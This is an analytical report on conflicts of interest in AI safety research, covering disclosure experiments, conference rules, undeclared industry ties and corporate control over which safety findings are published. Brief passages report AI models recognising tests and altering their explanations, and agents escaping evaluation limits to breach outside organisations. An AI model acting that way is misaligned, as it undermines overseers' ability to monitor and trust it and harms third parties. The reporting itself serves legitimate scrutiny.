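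Journals rely on peer reviewers to allow for conflicts of interest on other readers' behalf. For *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, Lippert, Callaham and Lo (2011) surveyed reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. The researchers knew of no earlier empirical work on how reviewers understood or used disclosures, though medical journals had been asking authors for them for years.

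### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

Disclosure can also affect what people do without improving what they believe. For *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and put them in pairs. One member of each pair advised the other on which of two lotteries with different prizes to choose. In a pilot test, 98 percent of people preferred lottery A, but in most pairs the adviser would win something only if the chooser took lottery B.

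The share of choosers who took B rose from 42 percent when advisers kept quiet about their conflict of interest to 76 percent when they had to disclose it. The choosers could see all the prizes and still thought A was better. Among those whose adviser had recommended B, disclosure lowered trust, but people also took the warning as a request for a favour. They were more anxious to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing.

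The effect shrank in later experiments when the disclosure came from a third party, when people chose in private or when they could change their minds. Most people read a system card in private, so this pressure should hardly affect them. It could matter more to an official who meets a company's safety team every month, or to an outside evaluator who works beside its staff. If the team's members have disclosed their shares in the company, an official who rejects their risk assessment may seem to be calling them corrupt.

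### When disclosure helps

In all these experiments, the advisers could not avoid their conflicts. Disclosure worked much better when Sah and Loewenstein let 101 new advisers choose how they were paid. The advisers could take $5 if the advisee's guess was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The conflicted option was chosen by 63 percent of advisers whose choice would stay secret, compared with 33 percent of those who would have to disclose it.

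The advice improved as a result, overshooting by an average of 8 dots with disclosure, compared with 62 without it. The share of advisees who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 percent. Most advisers who turned down the conflict gave an ethical reason, and they earned less than those who accepted it. The moral licensing effect also seemed to disappear, perhaps because advisers find it harder to excuse a bias that comes from a conflict they chose.

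In another experiment, with 248 university alumni, 39 percent of advisers accepted the conflict when there was no disclosure, compared with 16 percent when disclosure was compulsory and 23 percent when it was voluntary. Voluntary disclosure may have worked so well because the experimenters told advisees whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. A machine-learning paper without a conflict statement carries no such notice, so its readers may not realise that anything is missing.

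The deterrent may be weaker outside the laboratory. US federal law requires drug companies to publicly report their payments to doctors. The requirement seems to have had little effect on the average payment, and the money went to fewer doctors in larger amounts. Doctors may refuse a free lunch to stay off a public list but still accept a large consulting fee.

In AI research, the deterrent effect of disclosure depends on whether the researcher can refuse the interest. A professor can turn down a consulting contract or a gift from a company whose models she studies, and may do so to avoid declaring it in every paper. A safety employee who could refuse her shares only by taking a large pay cut is closer to the advisers who had no choice.

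Disclosure also helps when readers have something to compare the conflicted advice with. In a later study, Cain and colleagues found that people took a single piece of conflicted advice more or less at face value but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. Loewenstein and colleagues explain that this required nearly perfect conditions. People had to receive both pieces of advice at the same time, each correctly labelled, and the conflicted advice had to be clearly biased.

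Robertson likewise found that an unbiased adviser improved people's estimates more than anything else, and that disclosure helped when such an adviser was available. But people were poor judges of when they needed one, so he doubted that the market would supply enough unbiased advisers. For AI, this suggests publishing an independent assessment on the same day as the company's system card. If it comes out a month later, many readers will already have anchored on the company's figures.

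### From coin jars to safety reports

None of these experiments used safety publications. An anonymous student with a few dollars at stake and no professional standards may exaggerate more readily than a scientist who signs her work. But a scientist with several million dollars at stake has a much stronger financial incentive to exaggerate than the student did.

Researchers disagree about which laboratory results deserve more weight. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) accept that some experiments have found benefits from disclosure, but argue that many of these make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is deliberately lying. Safety reports rarely contain such clear signs. For example, a researcher who counts an ambiguous test as a pass has made a choice that many honest colleagues might defend. The argument therefore seems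 right for safety research, although Cain is not a neutral judge, because he helped run the most famous experiments that count against disclosure.

Reputation may restrain authors. Deck and Tracy ran a later coin-jar experiment, reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They warn that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. AI companies also compete, but customers mostly choose a model for what it can do, so a company that understates a risk probably loses few of them, particularly if the harm is rare or would take years to appear. Loewenstein and colleagues review work suggesting that sanctions and repeated feedback may also make disclosure more effective, but they consider both impractical where bias is hard to identify.

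The effect of disclosure also depends on how much the reader knows. Without advice, Robertson's participants misjudged the value of the jars by $11.65 on average, more than four times the error he calculated for the original advisers. When they rejected biased advice, they fell back on their own inaccurate guesses. He concluded that disclosure is more useful when the adviser knows little more than the reader, and can do harm when the adviser knows much more. That warning applies to reports on unreleased models, because readers cannot rerun the tests.

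The experiments compare people who know about a conflict with people who do not, but readers of a system card already know who employs its authors. The authors know this, so if warning readers about a conflict makes people feel free to exaggerate, the authors may already feel free to do so. The most relevant result for system cards is that readers who know about a conflict still correct for it too little.

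Disclosure helps readers more when the interest is hidden, as when a university researcher consults for a company or an outside evaluator is negotiating for a job at the company being evaluated. Readers could not have guessed these ties, and the researchers could have avoided them. Even then, readers can adjust only the results they see, not a dangerous test result that the company left out of its report.

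## What AI research actually discloses

Readers can take an author's interests into account only if the author declares them. In AI research, whether authors must declare their interests depends on where they publish. Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals, and companies post much safety work directly on their own websites.

### What conferences and journals require

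Of the three main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), NeurIPS has the most detailed disclosure rule. NeurIPS (2026) requires two statements in every accepted paper. In the first, authors list any outside support for the work in the 36 months before submission, including staff, hardware and cloud computing. In the second, they list financial relationships outside the work, over the same period, with any organisation that might seem to have influenced the paper. The amount doesn't matter, but authors can leave out the organisation they name as their primary affiliation.

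ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to disclose financial "or other substantive" conflicts when they submit a paper. Its example is industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's product. A good deal of safety research fits this description. At first only a few senior organisers see the disclosure, because reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote the paper. The published version must include a brief summary of the disclosure.

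For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires authors to say how they used AI tools, but it only recommends the ethics statement, where they might mention sponsorship or conflicts. In its code of ethics, which every author must acknowledge, ICLR tells researchers to report any possible conflicts, but the code provides no form for doing so.

Suppose a professor tests a company's unreleased model for dangerous capabilities. The company gave her early access and $20,000 in computing credits. She also spent a sabbatical there two years ago and owns $50,000 of its shares. At NeurIPS she must declare the credits and the sabbatical. She should probably declare the shares too, since they are a financial relationship, but NeurIPS's examples are all payments, jobs and donations. NeurIPS does not mention access to models, so she has to decide whether it counts as support. At ICML she has to make that judgement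 about all four interests. At ICLR she could publish the paper without mentioning any of them.

A safety researcher who works for the same company and owns $3 million of its shares would have to declare even less at NeurIPS. Once she has listed the company as her affiliation, she does not have to disclose anything else about it, including her shares.

These conferences mostly use "conflict of interest" to mean a reason why someone should not review a particular paper. Authors list their recent employers, relatives, supervisors and co-authors on a submission website so that the organisers don't assign their papers to people close to them. NeurIPS makes the employment history public, so a determined reader could find out about the professor's sabbatical there, but not about her shares.

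The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the leading conferences on language technology. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, pointed out that ACL's code of ethics did not require authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement. ACL has since said that its publication ethics policy covers plagiarism, the use of language models in reviews and disclosures about authors' control of papers, but it did not mention money. ACL conferences also publish a checklist with each paper. The topics named in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) include data, training and computing costs, so a reader can learn how much computing power a project used without learning who paid for it.

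FAccT, a smaller conference on fairness and accountability, asks authors what their funders controlled, whereas the other conferences ask only who paid them. In FAccT's *funding sources disclosure*, the organisers announced that from 2023 authors would have to describe what each employer, funder or sponsor did at every stage, including designing the study, providing and analysing the data, approving the manuscript and deciding to submit it. Authors must also declare financial interests in any organisation that the paper may affect, which would include shares.

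Many journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which has a standard disclosure form. DergiPark's *Conflicts of Interest* summarises the rule as requiring authors to disclose all financial and personal relationships that might bias their work or appear to. Some journals are more specific. *Conflicts of interest*, from the Iraqi university journal TJPS, lists employment, consultancies, stock ownership and other equity among the interests to declare. The professor would have to declare her shares there, but she might still be unsure whether to declare her early access to the model.

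### Publications without an editor

AI researchers usually post a preprint, a version that has not been peer reviewed, long before a paper's final version appears. NeurIPS requires its two statements only in the final version of an accepted paper, so a preprint may omit them and a rejected paper may circulate for years without them. For ICLR 2027, authors submitted papers in September 2026 and will upload final versions in mid-February. If they post a preprint when they submit, people may read it for five months before the final version exists, which is long enough for a company to release a model and replace it.

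AI companies write and approve their own system cards and research posts and publish them on their own websites. No outside editor is involved, so the company also decides what to tell readers about the authors' interests. Applying NeurIPS's rule to a system card would add little, because the rule would let the company's employees leave out their employer. FAccT's questions would reveal more, because the company would have to say who chose the tests, whether lawyers or executives reviewed the draft, and who decided to publish it. Any AI company could voluntarily answer these questions in its next system card.

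### Company authors in language research

Bosten and Kleinberg wanted to know how often companies were involved in research on language technology. They downloaded the papers that ACL's conferences and journals had published since 2000 and, after removing faulty records, kept 58,687. They searched the authors' affiliations for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH".

Of the papers studied, 27.65 percent had at least one author with a company affiliation, and 2.68 percent had only company authors. The share with a company author stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 percent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was higher at the most prestigious conferences, reaching 35 percent at EMNLP over the whole period, compared with 18 percent at workshops.

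Bosten and Kleinberg call every one of these papers a conflict of interest. That seems too broad, because a Google employee's paper on Finnish grammar may have no bearing on Google's profits. Their method also misses grants, consulting contracts and former jobs. Disclosure rules exist mostly to reveal ties like these, since an author's affiliation is already printed under their name.

Hagendorff and Meding searched papers up to 2019 and found almost no conflict statements. An early version of NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* was in force in 2020. Nobody seems to have repeated the search since, so it is unclear how many NeurIPS authors now comply.

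### Declared and undeclared ties in social media research

The best evidence on undeclared ties comes from social media research, a neighbouring field. Its researchers depend on companies for data much as safety researchers depend on them for models, and some of the companies are the same. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals.

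For each author, the researchers searched public records for employment by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, funding from them, or collaboration with their employees. They counted a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

| Type of tie | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
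| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| Any tie that a reader could identify from the paper | 20% |
| Any author's tie, including those found in public records | 49% |
| Any tie of an author or editor | 66% |
| Any tie of an author, editor or reviewer (estimate) | 80% |

Readers could therefore have learned of a tie from fewer than half of the papers that had one. In 227 papers the authors declared no competing interests, and 42 percent of those papers had ties anyway. Disclosure did not clearly improve over the years, and authors with long-standing ties were not clearly more likely to declare them. All of these journals had disclosure rules and editors to enforce them, so adopting a rule evidently does not ensure disclosure.

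The 49 percent figure depends on a broad definition of a tie, which includes collaboration, the most common kind. A sociologist who had written one paper with a Microsoft researcher would count, even if she received no money and her new paper was about Instagram. Many readers would care less about that than about a grant from Meta. But the mix of employment, funding and collaboration was similar in papers that disclosed a tie and papers that did not, so the undisclosed ties were not just old co-authorships.

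The researchers probably also missed many ties. When they checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They had no such check for most authors.

Thirty-four percent of academic editors had ties, compared with 21 percent of authors. Editors who had a recent tie at the time handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. None of those papers mentioned the tie, though the editors may have told the journals privately. In 11 percent of the papers handled by editors with ties, the editor had recently published with at least one author. The researchers found no such case among editors without ties.

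The 80 percent figure is the least certain. Reviewers are normally anonymous, but 82 agreed to be named, and about 30 percent of them had recent ties. If that rate held for all reviewers and each paper had two, about half of all papers would have at least one reviewer with a tie. Applying that share to the 101 papers with no known tie would raise the total to about 83 percent, while the researchers' own statistical model gives 80. The rate of ties may be different among reviewers who did not agree to be named.

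### Meta's award recipients

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand recipients of its grants or fellowships. A search of OpenAlex, a public database of research, found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta or Facebook as a funder.

This comparison is between people and papers, so it does not establish that more than half of the recipients hid their funding. If each recipient had published two papers with Meta's money, the 472 acknowledgements would cover less than a quarter of those papers. If most recipients had published nothing from their awards, nearly everyone could have complied. Some of the 472 papers may also have come from researchers with direct grants, whom the blog did not list.

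The same article describes cases that are easier to interpret, in which authors acknowledged a company's funding but declared no competing interests. According to the article, researchers usually do this because they consider such ties irrelevant, not because they want to hide them. It also notes that authors disagree about whether special access to a company's data counts as a competing interest, as the professor might about early access to a model.

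The same four researchers wrote the 2025 article and the 2026 study and call for stronger disclosure rules in both, so neither independently confirms the other. One of them, Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, has since made the argument in her own discipline.

### The philosophers' letter

AI companies now pay for a good deal of work by philosophers, particularly in AI ethics, through university centres, fellowships and consulting. According to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), O'Connor told the magazine *Science* that industry and philosophy had become much more closely connected in the past five years. Few philosophy journals had disclosure rules that reflected this change, but Philosophy of Science's *publishing ethics* requires every author to declare competing interests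 at submission.

In July 2026, O'Connor and Craig Callender, of the University of California, San Diego, published an open letter asking all philosophy journals to do the same. They ask authors to disclose any potential conflict that would reasonably appear to relate to their research (letter reproduced in Leiter Reports 2026). *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* explains that the two had studied how tobacco companies influenced science. A company can support honest researchers whose topics happen to suit it, without paying anyone to lie. About 170 people had signed the letter by the time the article appeared, and an editor of *The Journal of Philosophy* replied that the journal would consider the proposal.

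*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, supports compulsory disclosure of industry funding but objects to several other parts of the letter. Readers can check a philosopher's argument for themselves, whereas they cannot see the data a scientist threw away, but the essay argues that a philosophy paper also reflects choices they cannot see. The author may have ignored an awkward question, or spent pages on a weak objection and two sentences on a strong one.

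One of these would require authors to declare close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies. The essayist thinks this is too broad, but dropping the clause altogether would leave a large gap. NeurIPS asks about authors' own financial relationships, so a researcher in Holden Karnofsky's position could arguably complete its form without mentioning his wife's shares in Anthropic. Journals could require authors to declare their spouses' financial interests but not their friendships.

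The letter also calls for retroactive disclosures. The essayist objects that this holds people to a norm that didn't exist when they submitted their work, and that failing to disclose may call for a correction but not a retraction. This objection is fair for philosophers whose journals never asked for disclosures, but weaker for the social media researchers, because *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* already had disclosure rules when their papers were published. A philosophy journal could invite authors to add a disclosure to old papers without penalising those who decline.

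Other philosophers worried about the burden of disclosure. Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, doubted that he could work out who had sponsored all his conference trips over twenty years. O'Connor and Callender replied that paid travel was one of the drug industry's best-known gifts to doctors, and that inconvenience was no reason to leave such influence hidden. Another commenter suggested that each researcher keep a public register of interests and link to it from every paper. This would suit AI research particularly well, because researchers can also include the link in preprints and blog posts that no editor has seen.

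Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, asked whether journals would eventually refuse papers with industry funding. Callender answered that the letter asked only for transparency, although he personally favoured cutting ties in special cases such as tobacco and public health. Greco was not reassured, and feared that colleagues hostile to AI would use the disclosures to decide whom to shun. ICML's procedure offers some protection, since reviewers normally judge papers without seeing the disclosures and readers see them only after acceptance.

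### Interests on the other side

More broadly, the essayist objects that the letter focuses on the wrong bias. Most philosophical work on AI is critical of it, and according to the essayist, journals and funders reward philosophers for finding problems. Professors also have reasons to dislike AI, which has filled their courses with machine-written essays and may lower the value of their expertise. The essayist argues that if money from AI companies is a conflict of interest, a career built on criticising them is one too.

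By the definition used here, a philosopher who stands to gain a job or a promotion from criticising AI has an individual conflict of interest. But readers already know that nearly every academic wants to publish and be promoted, so declaring this on every paper would achieve little. Declaring a consulting contract with an AI company is more informative, because some authors have one and others don't.

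The essay's argument about foundations is harder to dismiss. It singles out the Mellon Foundation, a dominant funder of the humanities, which decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants. When Lin made a similar point, O'Connor replied that industry is different because it is often protecting a dangerous product. A foundation does not lose sales when a philosopher reaches an unwelcome conclusion. But O'Connor and Callender also argue that a funder can skew a field by choosing which honest researchers to support, and a foundation can do that as easily as a company. According to the essay, the letter asks for disclosure of all external funding, which would include a Mellon grant. The essayist suspects that declaring a Mellon grant would not hurt the recipient, because most colleagues approve of Mellon's aims, while declaring a grant from an AI company could damage an author's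 reputation.

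## How commercial interests shape which safety findings are published

Companies influence which safety findings the public can read by choosing which risks to study and who may see the data. Their managers then review the draft, set the release date and settle the wording. Disclosure forms record an author's grants and shares, but not the studies a company never started or the results it never released.

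Suppose researchers at an AI company suspect its chatbot makes some lonely users emotionally dependent on it. The company may face lawsuits and pressure to make the product less engaging if a study confirms this, but gains only a little goodwill if the study finds nothing. Even if none of the researchers owned shares, their managers would have a reason to want them to study something else.

### Which risks companies study

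Companies also have commercial reasons to study safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example of the third. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that the raters prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful, which gave companies a strong commercial reason to fund more of it.

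Delaney and colleagues' count of published work fits this account fairly well. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about better ways of using human feedback, and 24 percent were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal calculations into concepts that people understand. Only one paper was about "model organisms", models that researchers build to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem. None was about the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting both topics, along with designs that are safe from the start, because they saw little commercial reason for that to change.

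These figures are more than two years old, and they cover only what the companies published. Interpretability results are fairly harmless to release, whereas some work on resisting attacks could help attackers. A low count may therefore mean that a company studied a topic and kept the results private. The count also left out research on the risks of products already in use, so a study of users who are dependent on chatbots would not have been counted.

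More recent work does not seem to include a comparable count. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers AI research in general, found that the share of papers with industry funding had fallen by 14 percent since 2020, while other researchers engaged more with the industry-funded papers. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that, inside companies, work on harms such as bias will always struggle to compete with projects that more obviously make money. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about incentives.

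How a company earns money also affects which findings would cost it revenue. Suppose researchers studying dependence recommend a change that reduces the time people spend with the chatbot by a fifth. A company that charges a fixed monthly subscription loses nothing unless some users cancel, but one that is paid for each advertisement shown loses about a fifth of its advertising revenue.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the company's move towards advertising in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay reported by Scripps News, she argued that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor", including their medical fears and relationship problems. She warned that an advertising business built on this archive would create incentives to influence users in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. She also thought OpenAI might already be weakening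 its principles to maximise engagement. Her resignation shows that someone with inside knowledge took the danger seriously, but it is not evidence that OpenAI suppressed a finding.

### How much companies and universities differ

The most detailed comparison of company and university research comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to class 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received a share of the credit.

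Companies concentrated on work done before release, mainly training models to behave well and testing them. Universities produced most of the influential research on ethics and bias. The researchers also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words connected with high-stakes uses and harms, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "persuasion". After dividing the credit for papers, they found such words in 67 of 1,527 company papers (4 percent) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6 percent). These percentages are the study's best-known results, and they are shares of all generative AI research, not of safety research.

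Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI products in use, but by the same measure universities neglected them almost as much. If the companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 papers on these risks in more than five years, instead of 67. If each paper were an independent draw, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred times. But a slightly different list of keywords could easily add or remove 26 papers.

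The table shows where the gap comes from. The percentages in brackets are shares of each group's total output, calculated from the study's figures.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Proportion classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) | 38% |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) | 55% |
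| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) | 94% |

Companies fell well behind universities only in medicine, misinformation and finance. Many universities have medical and business schools, so they would probably publish more on medicine and finance even if companies had no commercial motive to avoid those subjects. On accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, companies published at twice the universities' rate. This fits Delaney and colleagues' point about usefulness, since customers want a model that makes fewer mistakes.

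Findings about persuasion, flattery and addiction would most directly threaten a company that profits from engagement. Companies and universities published on these subjects at almost the same rate. Six company papers are too few to establish that commercial interests had no effect, but they don't support the idea that companies avoid these subjects more than universities do.

The study's search picked up many papers that had nothing to do with safety. It included any paper with "financial" in its abstract, even one about predicting share prices, and only 18 percent of the finance papers were safety research. The study also left out system cards, where companies report some of their tests for persuasion. Companies devoted a larger share of their research to safety than universities did, 16 percent compared with 12 percent.

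One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, is affiliated with the publisher O'Reilly Media, which gives him an interest in how AI companies treat copyright. This interest has little bearing on the main result, because only five of the papers are about copyright.

### Who can see how people use a model

Universities are a poor baseline for another reason. Studying dependence on a chatbot properly requires months of conversations from many users, which the company has. Outside researchers can ask volunteers to share their chats, but the most dependent users may be the least willing. If companies keep these records to themselves, they reduce the number of university papers as well as their own. The gap between 4 and 6 percent could then understate the effect of commercial interests, because those interests would have lowered both figures.

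Companies also hold reports of safety incidents, the data they used to adjust their models and the results of internal tests. Strauss and colleagues describe keeping this material secret as an economically rational response to competition and the risk of lawsuits. A log that shows a chatbot encouraging a teenager's self-harm could become evidence in court, and the company gains little by sharing it with academic researchers. According to the same study, academic partnerships usually give researchers narrow access and require the company's approval to publish. Strauss and colleagues do not count how often companies have refused access or approval, so the size of the effect is unknown.

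Privacy is a serious reason for keeping conversations confidential, but companies have found ways to publish some information without exposing individuals. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. Strauss and colleagues object that it covers people who use Anthropic's own app but not the customers of businesses that build products on its models. Anthropic's share prospectus also mentions an economic index with aggregated information about how people use Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Such an index can help an economist work out which occupations use Claude, but it would not help a psychologist find out whether a particular group of users had become more isolated.

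Outside evaluators sometimes get closer access, but they too have to agree terms with the company.

### What happens in internal review

Once the researchers have written a paper, the company can ask for changes or block its publication. Some review is good practice, because a paper may contain errors or reveal a trade secret. A company also gains by removing a sentence that a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer could quote. Most of what outsiders know about this stage comes from staff who spoke to journalists.

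The best-documented case is from 2020, when Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* drew on internal documents and interviews to describe Google's new review of papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

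Google treated the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content and bias in its own services as sensitive topics, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Google asked researchers to consult three departments before starting work on such topics, so the policy could affect which questions they studied as well as what they published. A scientist who expected the departments to object might reasonably have chosen another subject.

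Dave and Dastin, reporting for Reuters, described a paper about the kind of system YouTube uses to choose videos. A draft that Reuters saw raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean they should hide from the real challenges. Google declined to comment, but had explained the policy on an internal page, saying that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

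These documents make the case stronger than anonymous testimony alone would. They do not show how often Google interfered, because nobody outside the company knows how many papers went through the review unchanged.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its controls on releasing research. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share papers that revealed innovations competitors could use or that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could continue to contribute.

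ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepMind also blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' models because it did not want to appear hostile. If companies avoid criticising their rivals for fear of retaliation, the public cannot count on competitors to reveal the faults that a company does not disclose itself.

Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in DeepMind's publications on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, and suggested that the company might be holding back research for competitive reasons. But their figures also show notable declines at Microsoft and three of the universities in the study, where DeepMind's policy did not apply. DeepMind's move from pure research to building Gemini could also explain part of its decline.

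OpenAI faced a similar accusation about its economic research. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four people told WIRED that the company had become more guarded about publishing work on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

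OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the scope of its economic research team and that the team did rigorous work, including on disruption. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes an internal memo by OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. Kwon argued that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but he wanted it to "build the solutions" as well. He said people expected the company to take responsibility for outcomes because it was releasing AI as well as studying it.

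That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it could be a bad rule for a research team. If economists can publish a problem only when OpenAI has a solution, the problems that nobody can solve will stay private the longest. It is unclear whether managers applied Kwon's view this way. The research was also about jobs and the economy, so the case is only indirect evidence about how OpenAI treats research on dangerous models.

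Strict review has a drawback for the company, because many researchers want to publish. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer". Nolan reports an estimate by the data company Zeki that DeepMind was hiring about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed, but current and former staff mainly mentioned other causes, such as higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the shares on offer at OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that fears losing its scientists has some reason to let them publish, though the most valuable staff are probably those who build models.

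### When findings appear and how they read

A company can reduce the effect of an unwelcome finding by publishing it late. Nolan reports that DeepMind's rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Suppose a company discovers in January that its model's safeguards are weaker than a rival's, and publishes the finding in July. If it replaces the model in April, the paper will describe a product that few people still use, and customers will already have chosen between the two models without knowing about the difference. Nobody has reported that DeepMind delayed a safety paper for this purpose, but an embargo makes it possible.

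Companies publish a system card when they release a model, so a commercial decision sets the date. Anthropic also plans to publish a separate Risk Report every three to six months. A regular schedule gives managers less freedom to wait for a convenient moment. But the company still decides what to include. Its first Risk Report concentrated on a small number of catastrophic risks, so a finding about lonely chatbot users would probably not fit.

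The wording of an announcement affects readers even when a company publishes all its results. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as its most capable and best-aligned system. In one of OpenAI's own safety tests, harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with an earlier model to 3.4 percent with Astra. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra sometimes recognised a test and changed its explanations. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes both results. The lower rate is harder to interpret because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. A customer who read only the launch announcement's main claim would not know this.

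### When companies publish findings that hurt them

OpenAI nevertheless published the result about Astra's reasoning, which could only make its flagship product look less safe. Companies have published more damaging findings too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident that August. A lawsuit, a subpoena from California's attorney general and a federal investigation followed the incident, so OpenAI might have said as little as possible if it had considered only its commercial interests.

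However, OpenAI could not have kept the whole incident secret, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. According to OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that its agents had probably carried out the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Those organisations could also have discovered the breaches and spoken about them.

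Incidents with outside victims are therefore a fairly easy test of a company's honesty. A harder test is a finding that outsiders would have been unlikely to make, such as a pattern in private conversations or a failure in a model that the company never released. The result about Astra's reasoning is closer to this kind of finding, and it counts in OpenAI's favour, but outsiders cannot compare it with any results that OpenAI may have left out.

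Withholding some safety findings protects the public. If researchers find prompts that make a model explain how to culture a dangerous virus, publishing them would help terrorists before it helped anyone else. Delaney and colleagues also point out that some safety techniques make models more capable, so a company may withhold them from competitors or foreign governments. Keeping such a technique secret might slow down a careless rival, but it would also leave the rival's model less safe.

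A company could often disclose that a problem exists and how severe it is while withholding the details. It might report that its safeguards failed in 12 of 100 attempts without printing the successful prompts. This would help distinguish secrecy meant to prevent misuse from secrecy meant to protect the business. The two reasons for secrecy that DeepMind's former researchers gave, that publishing could help competitors and make Gemini look bad, have little to do with preventing misuse.

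Anthropic says it shares "some" of its research on emerging risks on two of its blogs. It may have good reasons for withholding the rest, but readers cannot check them.

### Whether companies exaggerate or play down danger

Many critics worry about the opposite, that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their technology because doing so is good for business. Scott Alexander described three versions of this theory in October 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. One version is that talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, and another is that it distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism. The third and most popular version is that companies want regulation that only large, politically connected firms can satisfy.

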